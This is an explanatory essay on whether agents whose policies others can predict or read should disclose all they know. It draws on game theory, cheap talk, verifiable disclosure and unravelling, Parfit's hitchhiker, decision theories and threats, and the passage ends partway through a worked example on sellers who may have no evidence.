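# Should predictable or transparent agents always disclose the truth?

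## What is predicted and what is disclosed

Strategic disclosure is an informed agent's choice about how much of its knowledge to share with others whose decisions affect it. Economists study it through games in which one side knows something the other would like to know. In some cases, the others can also foresee how the agent will behave, because a good predictor models it, they know its reputation, or they can read its code. We need to distinguish what such an agent will do from what it knows in order to judge whether it should disclose everything to everyone. The argument for full disclosure is that a lie everyone foresees seems useless.

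The poker program Cepheus illustrates the distinction. It plays heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of the game with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that from January 2015 visitors to a website could inspect the program's strategy and play against it. The Computer Poker Research Group's *CFR+* page offers the source code of the solver that produced the strategy. A visitor could look up what Cepheus does as the dealer with a pair of aces in the first round of betting (it makes the last permitted raise less than 0.01% of the time), but not whether it was holding aces during a game. Publishing the strategy gave opponents almost no advantage, since even a perfect counter-strategy would win less than a thousandth of a big blind, the unit of stakes, per game on average.

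An agent's policy is its full rule for what it says and does in each situation it may face. Game theorists call this a strategy, which Bowling and colleagues define as a probability distribution over the available actions for each information set. An information set is a group of situations that the acting player cannot tell apart, such as all the deals that give it the same two cards and its opponent different ones. A policy is therefore a function from what the agent has seen to the probabilities of its actions. The agent's private information, or type, is the part of the input that others lack, such as its cards, costs or strength, so someone can know the policy perfectly and still not know the input.

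An agent is predictable if others can foresee its policy, perfectly or at least better than chance. They may do this by modelling the agent, as in decision theory's thought experiments where a near-perfect forecaster acts on its forecast before the agent chooses. They may also know the agent's reputation, which gives less exact knowledge because the policy also covers situations that haven't come up. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) describes one formal treatment of such partial knowledge, in which the listener assigns some probability to the speaker being the type who always reports honestly.

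The remaining route is readable code, and an agent whose policy others can inspect directly in this way is a transparent agent. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, model such agents. Each player submits a device, such as a computer program, that determines how the player acts and whether it reveals its type, depending on the devices the other players submit. Others can infer a player's type from its program if strong and weak players run different programs, but not if both run the same one. However, *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that asking agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

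### Ways of not telling

Full candour is a policy of truthfully disclosing all relevant private information to everyone concerned, whatever that information is. Concealment is any policy short of that, so it includes much more than lying. To define lying and truth-telling, Sobel assumes that each message has an accepted meaning of the form "the truth lies in this set of possibilities". A message is a lie if the set excludes the truth, true if the set includes it, and the whole truth only if the set contains nothing else.

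A student who scored 31 out of 50 in an examination can tell the whole truth ("I scored 31"), lie ("I scored 40"), say something true but vague ("I scored more than 25"), or say nothing. A student who sat several mock papers can also present selective evidence by showing the two best results, both genuine, and withholding the rest. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a similar case, in which a sender publicly commits to one experiment, then runs others in private and shows only the results it likes.

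Vagueness can persist even when the listener understands it completely. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its own policy alone, the speaker divides the possible values into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the true value. In the standard example, the values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the listener wants an action equal to the true value, and the speaker wants it 1/20 higher. The most detailed report possible in equilibrium then has three ranges, with breaks at 2/15 and 7/15.

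Deception is a separate matter. For Sobel, a message deceives if it leaves the listener with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. The student with the drawer may deceive without lying. Students could also lie without deceiving anyone. If those who passed always said "I failed" and those who failed always said "I passed", they would all be lying, but an employer who knew the custom would learn exactly who had passed.

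An agent can selectively disclose its plans as well as facts. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) gives a small example in which player A moves left or right and player B then picks one of two outcomes. A would get 0 or 2 on the left, and 1 or 3 on the right. A is cautious and compares the worst cases, so A goes right, where B's preferred outcome gives A 3 and B 2. Now suppose B first announces, truthfully and bindingly, that on the left it would pick the outcome worth 2 to A. The worst case on the left is now 2, so A goes left and gets 2, while B gets 3. A does worse because B disclosed its plan only for the left. If A had also known what B would do on the right, A would have gone right and received 3.

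The answer also depends on whether the listener can check the message. Cheap talk consists of unverifiable, non-binding messages that do not themselves affect anyone's payoff, such as the student's bare "I passed". A speaker can withhold a verifiable message, such as a certificate, but cannot fake it. Sobel turns cheap talk into verifiable disclosure by attaching a penalty to false claims so heavy that no speaker ever makes one. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead impose a rule that any set of types a player discloses must contain its true type.

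### What a listener makes of a message

A listener who knows the policy can use Bayesian updating to work out what to infer from each message. The listener starts with the probabilities they held before the message, then weights each possibility by how often the policy would produce that message if that possibility were true.

Suppose that half of all students passed, that there are no certificates, and that an employer knows how students talk. Those who passed always say "I passed". Of those who failed, one in four says it too and the rest admit the failure. When the employer hears "I passed", the probability that it is true is

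(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 4/5.

In a group of eight students, four passed and say so. Of the four who failed, one claims to have passed and three admit they failed. Hearing the claim raises the employer's belief that a student passed from 1/2 to 4/5, because one of the five students who make it failed. Averaged over all eight students, the employer's belief is still 1/2, since it is 4/5 for five students and zero for three. More generally, under Bayes's rule, no policy that the listener knows can raise the listener's belief on average.

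The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* uses similar arithmetic to pose a puzzle. If someone says "dog" and points to a dog four times in five and to a tree the fifth time, perhaps the word just means "dog with probability 0.8", in which case it is hard to say where the lie is. Sobel avoids the puzzle by relying on accepted meanings, which make the fifth utterance false however the listener interprets it. Even when the discount is right on average, it is wrong in each single case, so the one student in eight who lied is taken for someone who probably passed the examination. Sobel accordingly allows that a listener with accurate beliefs about the speaker's policy can still be deceived.

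With certificates the sums change. If everyone who passed can show one and does, an employer who sees none concludes that the student failed, and silence is as informative as a confession. (With a whole scale of marks the same reasoning may work its way down from the top, a process called unravelling.)

A policy in which failing students lie only one time in four requires commitment. Something must bind the student to the policy, and the employer must be able to see that before setting the wage. Suppose the employer pays 100 times the probability that the student passed, so that under this policy a claim to have passed earns 80 and an admission of failure earns 0. Without commitment, a student who has just failed would always rather claim to have passed. The employer foresees this, so the claim carries no information and the wage for it falls to 50. Theorists often use the case with commitment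 as a benchmark. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) lets a sender fix in advance a rule that sets the chance of each signal in each state of the world, and notes that the sender's payoff in that case is an upper bound on its equilibrium payoff when it can only show or withhold evidence.

### Three standpoints

Whether a policy is good for an agent depends on when we evaluate it. Ex ante means before the agent learns its private information, interim means after the agent has learned it but no one else has, and ex post means after everything is known. Brown University's *Bayesian Games* presents these as phases of a game. Endriss (2024), in *Bayesian Games*, writes them as three expected utilities. Ex ante utility averages over everyone's types, interim utility averages over the other players' types given the player's own, and ex post utility is calculated with everyone's type given.

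The student's employer has no secrets. If the employer knows the student's policy and the student follows it, the wages are as follows.

| Policy | Ex ante | Interim, passed | Interim, failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full candour | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| One failure in four claims a pass | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| Everyone stays silent | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A student has no reason to prefer any row before seeing the result, but cares a great deal about the choice afterwards. Under the middle policy, the employer finds ex post that one claimant in five was paid 80 but was worth nothing, and that the other four were each paid 20 less than they were worth. The figures in the ex ante column are equal because the wage is assumed to rise linearly with the employer's belief, and employers need not pay that way.

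Groups face the same difficulty. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguish six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when people's welfare is measured and whether decision rules must be incentive compatible, meaning that no type gains by pretending to be another. They give an example of a rule that is efficient among incentive-compatible rules but that the people concerned may unanimously reject. An updateless agent would not reopen the question in this way, because it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows, even if a different policy now looks better.

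### The argument for full candour

The tempting conclusion can now be set out in steps.

1. Others foresee the agent's policy, including when it would lie, blur or stay silent.
2. So they discount a policy of deceiving. Each message moves them only as far as the policy warrants.
3. So they read silence as bad news, since an agent with something good to show would have shown it.
4. So the agent gains nothing by concealment.
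5. So full candour is the agent's optimal policy.

This argument is better than it may look. The ex ante column above matches premise 4: the student gets 50 whatever the policy. But each "so" introduces a separate claim, and the last is weaker than it sounds. If concealment gains nothing, it follows only that candour is no worse, and in the table all three policies tie. The conclusion also covers everyone concerned, while the reasoning covers only a single audience that wants to know one thing. And Cepheus, which meets premise 1 about as well as any agent could, still plays with its cards hidden.

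Three sections test premise 1. "Honesty about what one will do" covers what foresight of a policy actually rewards, "Keeping to the rule after learning the secret" covers whether an agent will still follow the foreseen policy at the interim stage, and "Agents whose code can be read" covers the most literal form of foresight. "Evidence that can be shown and what silence reveals" covers premise 3, on silence. "Choosing a disclosure rule in advance" examines whether premise 4 follows from premise 2, that is, whether a listener who discounts correctly leaves the agent with nothing to gain.

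"Reasons to conceal that remain when the policy is known" discusses ordinary motives for secrecy, such as those in poker, that challenge premise 4. The other sections are about the conclusion. "Truthful reports to a listener who is bound" discusses whether candour is safe only when the listener has made a commitment of its own. "Disclosing only to those who disclose in return" discusses whether the conclusion should apply to "everyone", and "When full candour is the best policy" discusses what conditions would make step 5 hold.

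## Honesty about what one will do

The case for honesty is strongest when an agent speaks about its own future conduct. Parfit (1984) gives the standard example in *Reasons and Persons*. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver around stops. The man can't pay now, so he promises a large reward if the driver takes him home. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him, and paying will be worse for him once he is home. He therefore knows that he won't pay, and the driver can tell, so the driver leaves him in the desert.

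It may seem that he could just decide to keep the promise, since deciding would get him home. Parfit replies that he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. He would have to be a different sort of person, one who keeps promises even at a cost to himself. (Parfit calls people who can't deceive others transparent, but in the terms used so far the man is only predictable.)

*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online guide to the problem, describes a version with higher stakes. The traveller is dying of thirst, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his life studying facial expressions. Ekman asks whether the traveller can honestly promise to pay him $1,000 from a cash machine in town. He can tell whether the traveller would really pay, so he gives a ride to one who would and leaves behind one who wouldn't, whether that traveller lies or admits it.

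### How good the driver has to be

Let the rescue be worth V and the payment c, count being left behind as 0, and suppose the driver judges both kinds of traveller correctly with probability p. A traveller whose policy is to pay gets a ride with probability p and then hands over c. A traveller whose policy is to keep the money gets a ride only when the driver makes a mistake. Paying is the better policy if

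p(V − c) > (1 − p)V, that is, if p > V / (2V − c).

For V = 1,000,000 and c = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.5003, so a driver who is right 51 times in 100 is accurate enough. The threshold rises with the price, to 2/3 if the driver asks for half the value of the rescue and about 0.91 for nine tenths of it.

Critch, in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, makes a similar point about a predictor who is perfect 10% of the time and guesses at random otherwise. If Ekman were like that and guessed by tossing a coin, he would be right 55% of the time. Payers would get 549,450 on average and non-payers 450,000. Critch thinks we are in this position whenever someone who understands something of our character gives us an opportunity we could abuse.

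Using one figure for accuracy assumes that the driver makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose instead that a driver takes every payer and 9,995 of every 10,000 non-payers. Payers then get 999,000 on average and non-payers get 999,500, so it's better not to pay. If a driver takes only 2% of payers and 1% of non-payers, paying is still better (19,980 against 10,000). Whether it's better to pay depends on how much the policy changes the chance of a ride, compared with the price.

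### Translucent agents

Most people can deceive others some of the time. Parfit points out that it may then be best to remain never self-denying but appear trustworthy, so that one can join useful agreements and break promises when one can do so in secret. The philosopher David Gauthier needed an answer to this, because his *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends morality as a rational constraint on pursuing one's own interest. His constrained maximisers cooperate with people they expect to cooperate and refuse to be exploited by the rest, while straightforward maximisers do whatever is best for them in each choice. If agents are transparent, so that everyone can see their dispositions, constrained maximisers do better because others will cooperate with them. Gauthier then assumes only that agents are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but without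 certainty.

How much better depends on the stakes and on the population. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a player scores 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Half the population are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward maximisers. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate two times in three, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one into cooperating one time in five, and otherwise both defect. Constrained maximisers then average 0.411 and straightforward ones 0.400.

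If the straightforward maximisers get slightly better at deception and succeed one time in four, their expected payoff exceeds that of the constrained maximisers (0.417 against 0.403). With these payoffs and an even population, constrained maximisers do better only if successful recognition is more than three times as likely as being fooled. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, it has to be more than eleven times as likely. The traveller's threshold is so low because a ride is worth a thousand times its price.

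In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), Halpern and Pass consider leaks of a particular decision. Two firms each choose whether to sue the other. Suing gains a firm, say, 1, and being sued costs it 100. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. Suppose each believes the other will sue only if it learns that it is about to be sued. Then a firm is better off not suing if the chance of a leak is above 1%, because the expected loss from being sued outweighs the gain.

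Halpern and Pass change the definition of a rational player. In standard game theory, a player who considers switching strategies assumes the other players' strategies stay fixed. In their version, the player considers how the others would respond to the switch. The standard theory is the special case in which nobody would react. *Translucent Players* (2016) uses the idea to explain cooperation in social dilemmas. In one of its examples, the other player detects a switch with probability α and then changes strategy in response.

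Translucent players may cooperate if they have suitable beliefs about leaks, but Halpern and Pass's assumptions don't require them to have those beliefs. They assume that every player is rational in this new sense, believes that the others would stay rational even if that player switched strategies, and so on without end. These assumptions exclude a strategy only if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of some other strategy. The same test then applies to the strategies that remain. In the lawsuit game, cooperating gives 0 at best and suing gives −99 at worst, so cooperation survives the test, and suing does too.

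### Why pay after the ride?

Suppose the traveller has convinced the driver and now stands at the cash machine. Under causal decision theory, she should choose the act with the best effects. Nothing she does now can put her back in the desert, so she should keep the money. Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best news. She can already see that she is in town, so paying would give her no further good news, and she should again keep the money. According to *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, agents of both kinds know this in advance, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and they die.

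In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a theory on which the traveller pays. An agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. They compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one calculator gives 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, we can expect the other to give it too, although neither affects the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, and it weakens but doesn't disappear when the predictor is imperfect. At the cash machine, the traveller reasons that if her procedure gave the output "keep the money" in this situation, the driver would have left her behind.

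An updateless agent pays too, because the best policy to have chosen before the ride maps "I can see that I'm in town" to "pay $1,000". (Whether such an agent would also keep silent about facts belongs to "Keeping to the rule after learning the secret".)

Functional decision theory relies on dependencies that we have no method for detecting from raw data, which *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes as the theory's biggest open problem. Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on the theory for a journal, adds in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the agent has to suppose that a function gives an output it doesn't give. This is mathematically impossible, and he says Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out what would follow. Schwarz also rejects some of the theory's verdicts. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer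 $1, once. The theory says to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz replies that you are already facing blackmail, so you can no longer choose to avoid it.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Among people already in town, those who keep the money are $1,000 richer, but among people who break down in the desert, those who would pay do far better. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for its whole lifetime would care about the second comparison, but thinks the engineer has other options, such as building a causal agent who cares about other people or has a strong sense of pride. Parfit argues that it may be rational to make oneself trustworthy, but that this doesn't show it is rational to keep the promise when the time comes. Whoever is right, the driver only needs to know whether the traveller will pay.

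### Does the choice affect the prediction?

The threshold formula assumes that the driver's judgement depends on the traveller's policy, so that a different policy would probably have led to a different judgement. But the two might be correlated because they share a common cause. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smokers get cancer more often, yet a person who enjoys smoking gains nothing by giving it up. If the driver's reading of a face is correlated with the traveller's policy in this way, paying in town may be equally pointless.

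DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that in everyday cases a person's trustworthiness usually shapes both their decision and their expression. Someone who already knows how trustworthy they are, and how they are reasoning about it, learns nothing more about their expression from their decision. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the smoker who notices the urge to smoke (the "tickle") and so learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking.

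Suppose half of all travellers feel a pull to keep their word. Of these, 90% pay and 90% look honest. Among the others, both figures are 10%. Within each group, looking honest is independent of paying. Across all travellers, 82% of payers look honest and 18% of non-payers do. Putting 0.82 into the formula suggests that paying is clearly worthwhile. But a traveller who feels the pull has a 90% chance of looking honest whether or not she pays, so paying the $1,000 gains her nothing. Acquiring the pull before meeting the driver would help, since that raises the chance of looking honest from 10% to 90%.

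Whether this defence applies to the hitchhiker depends on what the driver reads in her face. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker* he also asks her, "Have you really thought through what you'll do?" and watches her face as she answers. If she has thought it through and concluded that she'll keep the money, he may be detecting that conclusion as well as her general disposition. DiGiovanni would call this ordinary causation, because seriously considering the betrayal produces the expression that gives her away.

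If so, a causal decision theorist can solve the problem by committing beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar idea to distinguish predictors from lesions. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected the agent to take that box and leave another $1,000 behind. A causal decision theorist would bind herself to leave the $1,000 if she could do so before the prediction. But if a lesion caused both smoking and cancer, she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that wouldn't affect her risk of cancer. The traveller should likewise want to bind herself to pay before the driver looks at her. She then has no choice to make in town, so, as DiGiovanni points out, she never has to act against causal decision theory.

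This only works if the commitment can influence the prediction. Suppose the driver formed his judgement yesterday from a file on the traveller, before she had any reason to commit. A causal agent can't change that judgement, so she keeps the money. A functional agent pays if she thinks the file let the driver reproduce her reasoning. DiGiovanni doubts that such cases are common enough to give functional agents an advantage in practice. This doubt seems reasonable for human drivers, who mostly rely on demeanour and past behaviour. It doesn't weaken the ordinary case for trustworthiness, since agents can usually build a reputation or sign a contract before others decide whether to trust them.

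### Credible threats

A driver who can tell that a promise is sincere can also tell that a threat is sincere. When I announce that I'll do something unless you comply, Parfit calls it a warning if doing it would be worse for you but not for me, and a threat if it would be worse for both of us. A threat-fulfiller always carries out their threats, however bad the consequences.

Suppose two people can produce 100 together and nothing apart, and one of them threatens to walk away unless she gets 90. If both are known to care only about their own gains, the threat is a bluff, because she would rather take 50 than nothing. If she is known to be a threat-fulfiller, the other person does better to accept 10. Parfit gives a more extreme example, in which two people are on a desert island and one has a bomb that could destroy it. If the bomb's owner becomes a threat-fulfiller who can't deceive anyone,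 he can make the other person work for him for as long as that person's life remains worth living. Parfit observes that a threat-fulfiller should welcome infallible lie detectors.

The defence is to become a threat-ignorer and be seen to be one. Threatening such a person is pointless, and a threat-fulfiller who did so anyway would have to carry out the threat. But ignoring threats is also risky. In Parfit's story, the owner of the bomb forgets that the worker has become a threat-ignorer and threatens to blow up the island over a coconut. The worker ignores the threat, and both die. Parfit uses the story to support his view that a disposition can be worth having even though some of the acts it leads to are irrational.

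In an appendix on a world without deception, Parfit argues that everyone gains if everyone becomes trustworthy, because agreements that need trust create new benefits. Threats, by contrast, mostly move benefits from one person to another. Each person could do better, whatever the others do, by becoming someone who carries out their own threats and ignores other people's, yet everyone could be worse off if they all did this. The weak might gain for a while by threatening mutual destruction, but they would lose that protection if the strong learned to ignore threats.

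DiGiovanni finds the same difficulty in bargaining between agents who can make binding commitments. Each has a reason to commit to a large demand before learning the other's, because the other may then give way. If both do so, they end up in the conflict each hoped to avoid, even though both were entirely honest about their intentions. Predictable agents therefore have a reason to be truthful about what they will do even when it is hostile, so this honesty is not a sign of goodwill.

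### Acting as if everyone knew

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a general rule for people who judge actions by their consequences. Before choosing an action, he imagines that choosing it causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is thinking about breaking a promise, he also counts the bad consequences of the other person having known all along that he would break it. These are often serious, because he usually made the promise in order to be believed. Hoffman quotes this rule and broadly agrees with it in *Taking integrity literally*.

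Christiano doesn't think that his choices literally reach into the past. People form expectations of him from their experience of him and of people like him, from his reputation, from his expression, and from reasoning about how he makes decisions. He thinks that nearly all of these give him a reason to act with integrity, so pretending that his choices do reach into the past gives about the right answer. A low chance of being caught matters less than one might expect, since someone who catches bad behaviour 5% of the time has to react ten times as strongly as someone who catches it 50% of the time to create the same incentive. The tickle defence weakens part of this argument, because some expectations, such as those people have already formed from others like him, may be correlated with his choice without depending on it.

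Taken literally, the rule can also go badly wrong. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Under the rule, a driver who assumes the other will foresee whatever he does should go straight, because the other would then swerve. If both reason this way, they crash. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, traces the error to confusing two readings of "if I do this, he expects it". I may accept it as a claim about evidence, because I think he has worked out what I will do. It doesn't follow that if I did something else, he would have expected that instead.

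Gibbard gives the example of someone who is good at arithmetic and has won prizes of $58 and $67, but can collect the money only by marking the correct total on a test. Whatever sum they are going to mark is probably right, but marking $130 won't make the total $130. Christiano recognises the problem. If he and someone else had to think of the same number between 1 and 20, he wouldn't assume that his choosing 17 made the other person know to choose it.

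A transparent agent may still be unpredictable to the agent it is playing against, even one with full access to how it works. Gibbard imagines two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian jumping game in which one player tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. Each robot can inspect the other's program. They can't both work out the other's move in time to respond, because one would then guarantee a match and the other a mismatch, and both can't happen.

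### Secrets kept with integrity

Christiano's rule sometimes calls for concealment. If a friend tells him a secret and he considers passing it on, he has to weigh the downside of the friend having known he would, which is that the friend would probably never have told him. A person who follows the rule keeps other people's secrets because they want others to be able to predict that they will.

He also makes an exception for lying. If refusing to answer a question would give away what he wants to hide, he will probably lie. Suppose a colleague asks him whether a friend is looking for a new job. If he says "no" whenever that is true and refuses to answer whenever the friend is looking, his refusal gives the friend away. (He could avoid this by refusing every time, which is discussed in "Reasons to conceal that remain when the policy is known".) Suppose instead that he always says "no", that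 everyone knows this, and that one friend in ten is looking. After hearing "no", the colleague still thinks there is a 10% chance that this friend is looking, so the secret is safe even though the colleague knows he would lie to keep it.

Hoffman objects to basing integrity on what other people would think, though he doesn't address this exception directly. He begins with Kant's case of a murderer who comes to the door looking for someone hiding inside. Hoffman says an honest person might slam the door, shout or fight, and that it would be fine if a lie occurred to them, but that they shouldn't train themselves to think of lies more readily. He treats Nazis looking for Anne Frank's family as a different case, because the danger then comes from the government itself and one may have reason to withhold cooperation from society in many ways.

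Christiano replies that a person hiding the family need only imagine letting people know that they would behave subversively if they were a dissident, not that they are one. Hoffman answers that even this would be dangerous under a Nazi regime, which didn't tolerate people with principles of their own. He concludes that the rule is "too leaky", because it would let a sufficiently violent group pressure someone into giving up their principles. He suspects that the solution is to separate the cooperative parts of a relationship, where people try to inform each other, from the adversarial parts, where they try to conceal things. Enemies can have both, for instance when they keep a line open to discuss surrender.

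The objection is a good one. If we had to imagine that everyone knew what sort of person we were, including the people searching the house, hiding someone would seem hopeless before we tried. The rule has to specify whose knowledge counts. It works best for people whose trust we want, and gives much less guidance about those who would use what they learn against us or someone we are protecting.

The same limit applies to the hitchhiker. Suppose she will make $1,000,000 if she gets home by morning, but the driver can see only that she wants a lift and will pay whatever she promises. That is enough for him to accept $1,000. If she also tells him what the journey is worth to her, he can ask for $900,000, and she would still rather promise and pay that than stay in the desert. She can't convincingly claim to this driver that she is in no hurry, but she can decline to discuss it and still keep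 her promise in full.

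## Evidence that can be shown and what silence reveals

A traveller who declines to say what a journey is worth to her keeps her secret only if the driver can't work it out from her refusal. Suppose travellers who are in no hurry can prove it, for example by showing a bus ticket for the next day. A driver who asks to see a ticket and is refused then has good reason to think the traveller is in a hurry, and to raise the price. Premise 3 of the argument for full candour extends this reasoning to silence in general.

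### How silence unravels

Suppose a product has quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it for free. Buyers don't know it, and pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no seller showed proof, buyers would pay the average, 2.5. Sellers of quality 3 or 4 would then get more by showing theirs. Once buyers expect this, they conclude that a silent seller has quality 1 or 2, and they pay 1.5. A seller of quality 2 now gets more by showing proof. Only the seller of quality 1 is left, so buyers pay a silent seller 1, which is what the worst seller would get anyway. Sellers and buyers can work through these steps in their heads before anyone speaks.

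*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) applies this reasoning to a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again and so has the strongest incentive to mislead. The monopolist sells apples in boxes that hold up to 100, and buyers know that the seller knows how many are in each box. If the seller gives no number, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers can take a vague statement like "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

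Grossman's conclusion also follows from a shorter argument. Any seller can show the exact quality, so no seller has to accept less than the product is worth. Buyers who know how sellers behave pay, on average, what the products are worth. Since no seller gets less than their product's worth and the average price equals the average worth, no seller can get more either.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, finds the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport any. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer in equilibrium adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that he withholds only very unfavourable information, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

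As with the students' wages, disclosure doesn't raise the average payoff, since a seller gets 2.5 on average whether everyone discloses or everyone stays silent. Unravelling only makes silence hard to sustain, because sellers who turn out to have good products want to disclose.

It also depends on sellers deciding what to show after they learn the quality. Suppose a seller has visibly bound itself to show nothing, whatever the quality turns out to be. Buyers who know this learn nothing from its silence and go on paying 2.5. So premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 1: whether silence is bad news depends on which policy the listener foresees, and under some policies it isn't news at all. (In an experiment covered in "Choosing a disclosure rule in advance", Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, found that senders with verifiable information conveyed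 less of it when they had more power to commit.)

### What the argument assumes

Even for sellers who decide after learning the quality, the result relies on five assumptions:

- Sellers can't fake the evidence.
- Showing it is free.
- Buyers know that the seller has it.
- Every seller wants buyers to think the quality is higher.
- Buyers are sceptical enough to work out what silence implies.

If sellers could fake the evidence, they would all claim quality 4, and buyers would ignore the claims and pay 2.5. Grossman's remedy is a warranty, such as a diamond seller's written promise to take the stone back if an objective party finds that it weighs less than stated. A warranty doesn't work for a claim that no third party can check, such as a promise that the product will make the buyer happy.

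A warranty can also replace disclosure. Nobody can easily check how well a factory built a car, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. Suppose a breakdown costs the owner 1,000 and happens to one in ten good cars and half of bad ones. A warranty that covers the whole loss makes both cars worth the same to the buyer, while costing the seller 100 on average for a good car and 500 for a bad one. The buyer no longer needs to know which car it is, and the seller gains nothing by keeping the quality secret. Grossman argues that if buyers dislike risk, they will suspect that any seller offering less than full cover is trying to mislead them.

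### When types don't all want to look better

The assumption that everyone wants to look better is stronger than necessary. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, study games in which any number of players can first show evidence about their types and then act. They start with which types want to masquerade as which others. A type wants to masquerade as another if it would do better when everyone believes it is that other type than when everyone knows the truth. In the example above, each seller wants to masquerade as every seller of higher quality.

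To deter concealment, listeners need a "worst-case type" for each message, meaning a type that could have sent the message and that no other possible sender wants to be mistaken for. If listeners respond as though that type sent the message, nobody gains by using the message to hide. For a seller's silence, the worst-case type is quality 1.

Suppose listeners attribute any unexpected message to a single type, and then act as they would if they knew the sender was that type. Hagenbach and her co-authors prove that full disclosure can then be an equilibrium if and only if two conditions hold:

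1. Every message that a player could send has a worst-case type.
2. Each type has a message of its own for which it is the worst-case type.

Players who can prove exactly what type they are meet condition 2 automatically. Condition 1 holds whenever there is no cycle of types that each want to pass for the next, such as A wanting to pass for B, B for C, and C for A.

The speaker in Crawford and Sobel's standard example meets condition 1. This speaker wants a slightly higher action than the listener does, and so would like to pass for a slightly higher type, but not a much higher one. No type wants to pass for a lower one, so there can be no circle, and the lowest value consistent with a message is always a worst case. The speaker could convey only a range through cheap talk, but full disclosure would be an equilibrium if the speaker could prove the value.

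The conditions also cover some debates before a vote. Hagenbach and colleagues describe a parliament in which experts and members may hold evidence about a proposal. Members can disagree about how good the proposal must be to earn their support, as long as better news never makes anyone like it less. If everyone can prove what they know, and each person's information is statistically independent of the others', full disclosure before the vote is an equilibrium.

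A circle arises when the listener doesn't know which way the speaker is biased. In one of their examples, an adviser has evidence about whether policy A or policy B is better, and secretly prefers one of them. An adviser who prefers A but has evidence for B would like to pass for someone with evidence for A, while one who prefers B but has evidence for A would like to pass for someone with evidence for B. If the decision-maker assumes that silent advisers are hiding evidence for B, and so chooses B, advisers who prefer B can get it by hiding evidence for A. The reverse assumption gives advisers who prefer A the same opportunity.

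The decision-maker may still deter silence by keeping the status quo when advisers stay silent. This works if every adviser likes the status quo even less than the policy they oppose, and if the decision-maker would rather keep it than choose between A and B without the evidence. If either condition fails, some evidence stays hidden, even though nobody can fake it, advisers can show it for free, and everyone knows they have it.

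Giving people more ways to communicate can also make full disclosure harder. Hagenbach and colleagues give an example with four types in which full disclosure is an equilibrium until an additional vague message becomes available. Three of the types can send that message. Listeners have no safe way to interpret it, because whichever type they attribute it to, another of the three wants to be mistaken for that type.

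### A speaker who may have nothing to show

Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. In 1985, the accounting theorist Ronald Dye analysed a case where listeners can't tell, because a manager may have no information about the firm's future value. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one with no news.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a seller has no evidence with probability q, whatever the quality. Sellers without evidence have to stay silent, and they can't prove that they have none. Sellers with evidence show it only if the quality is above some cut-off t. The silent sellers are then a mixture of

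- a share q of all sellers, who have no evidence and whose average quality is 1/2, and
- a share (1 − q)t of all sellers, who are hiding evidence and whose average quality is t/2.

Buyers pay the average quality of this mixture. A seller exactly at the cut-off gets the same price by showing the evidence as by hiding it, so the average must equal t:

t = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q)t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q)t].

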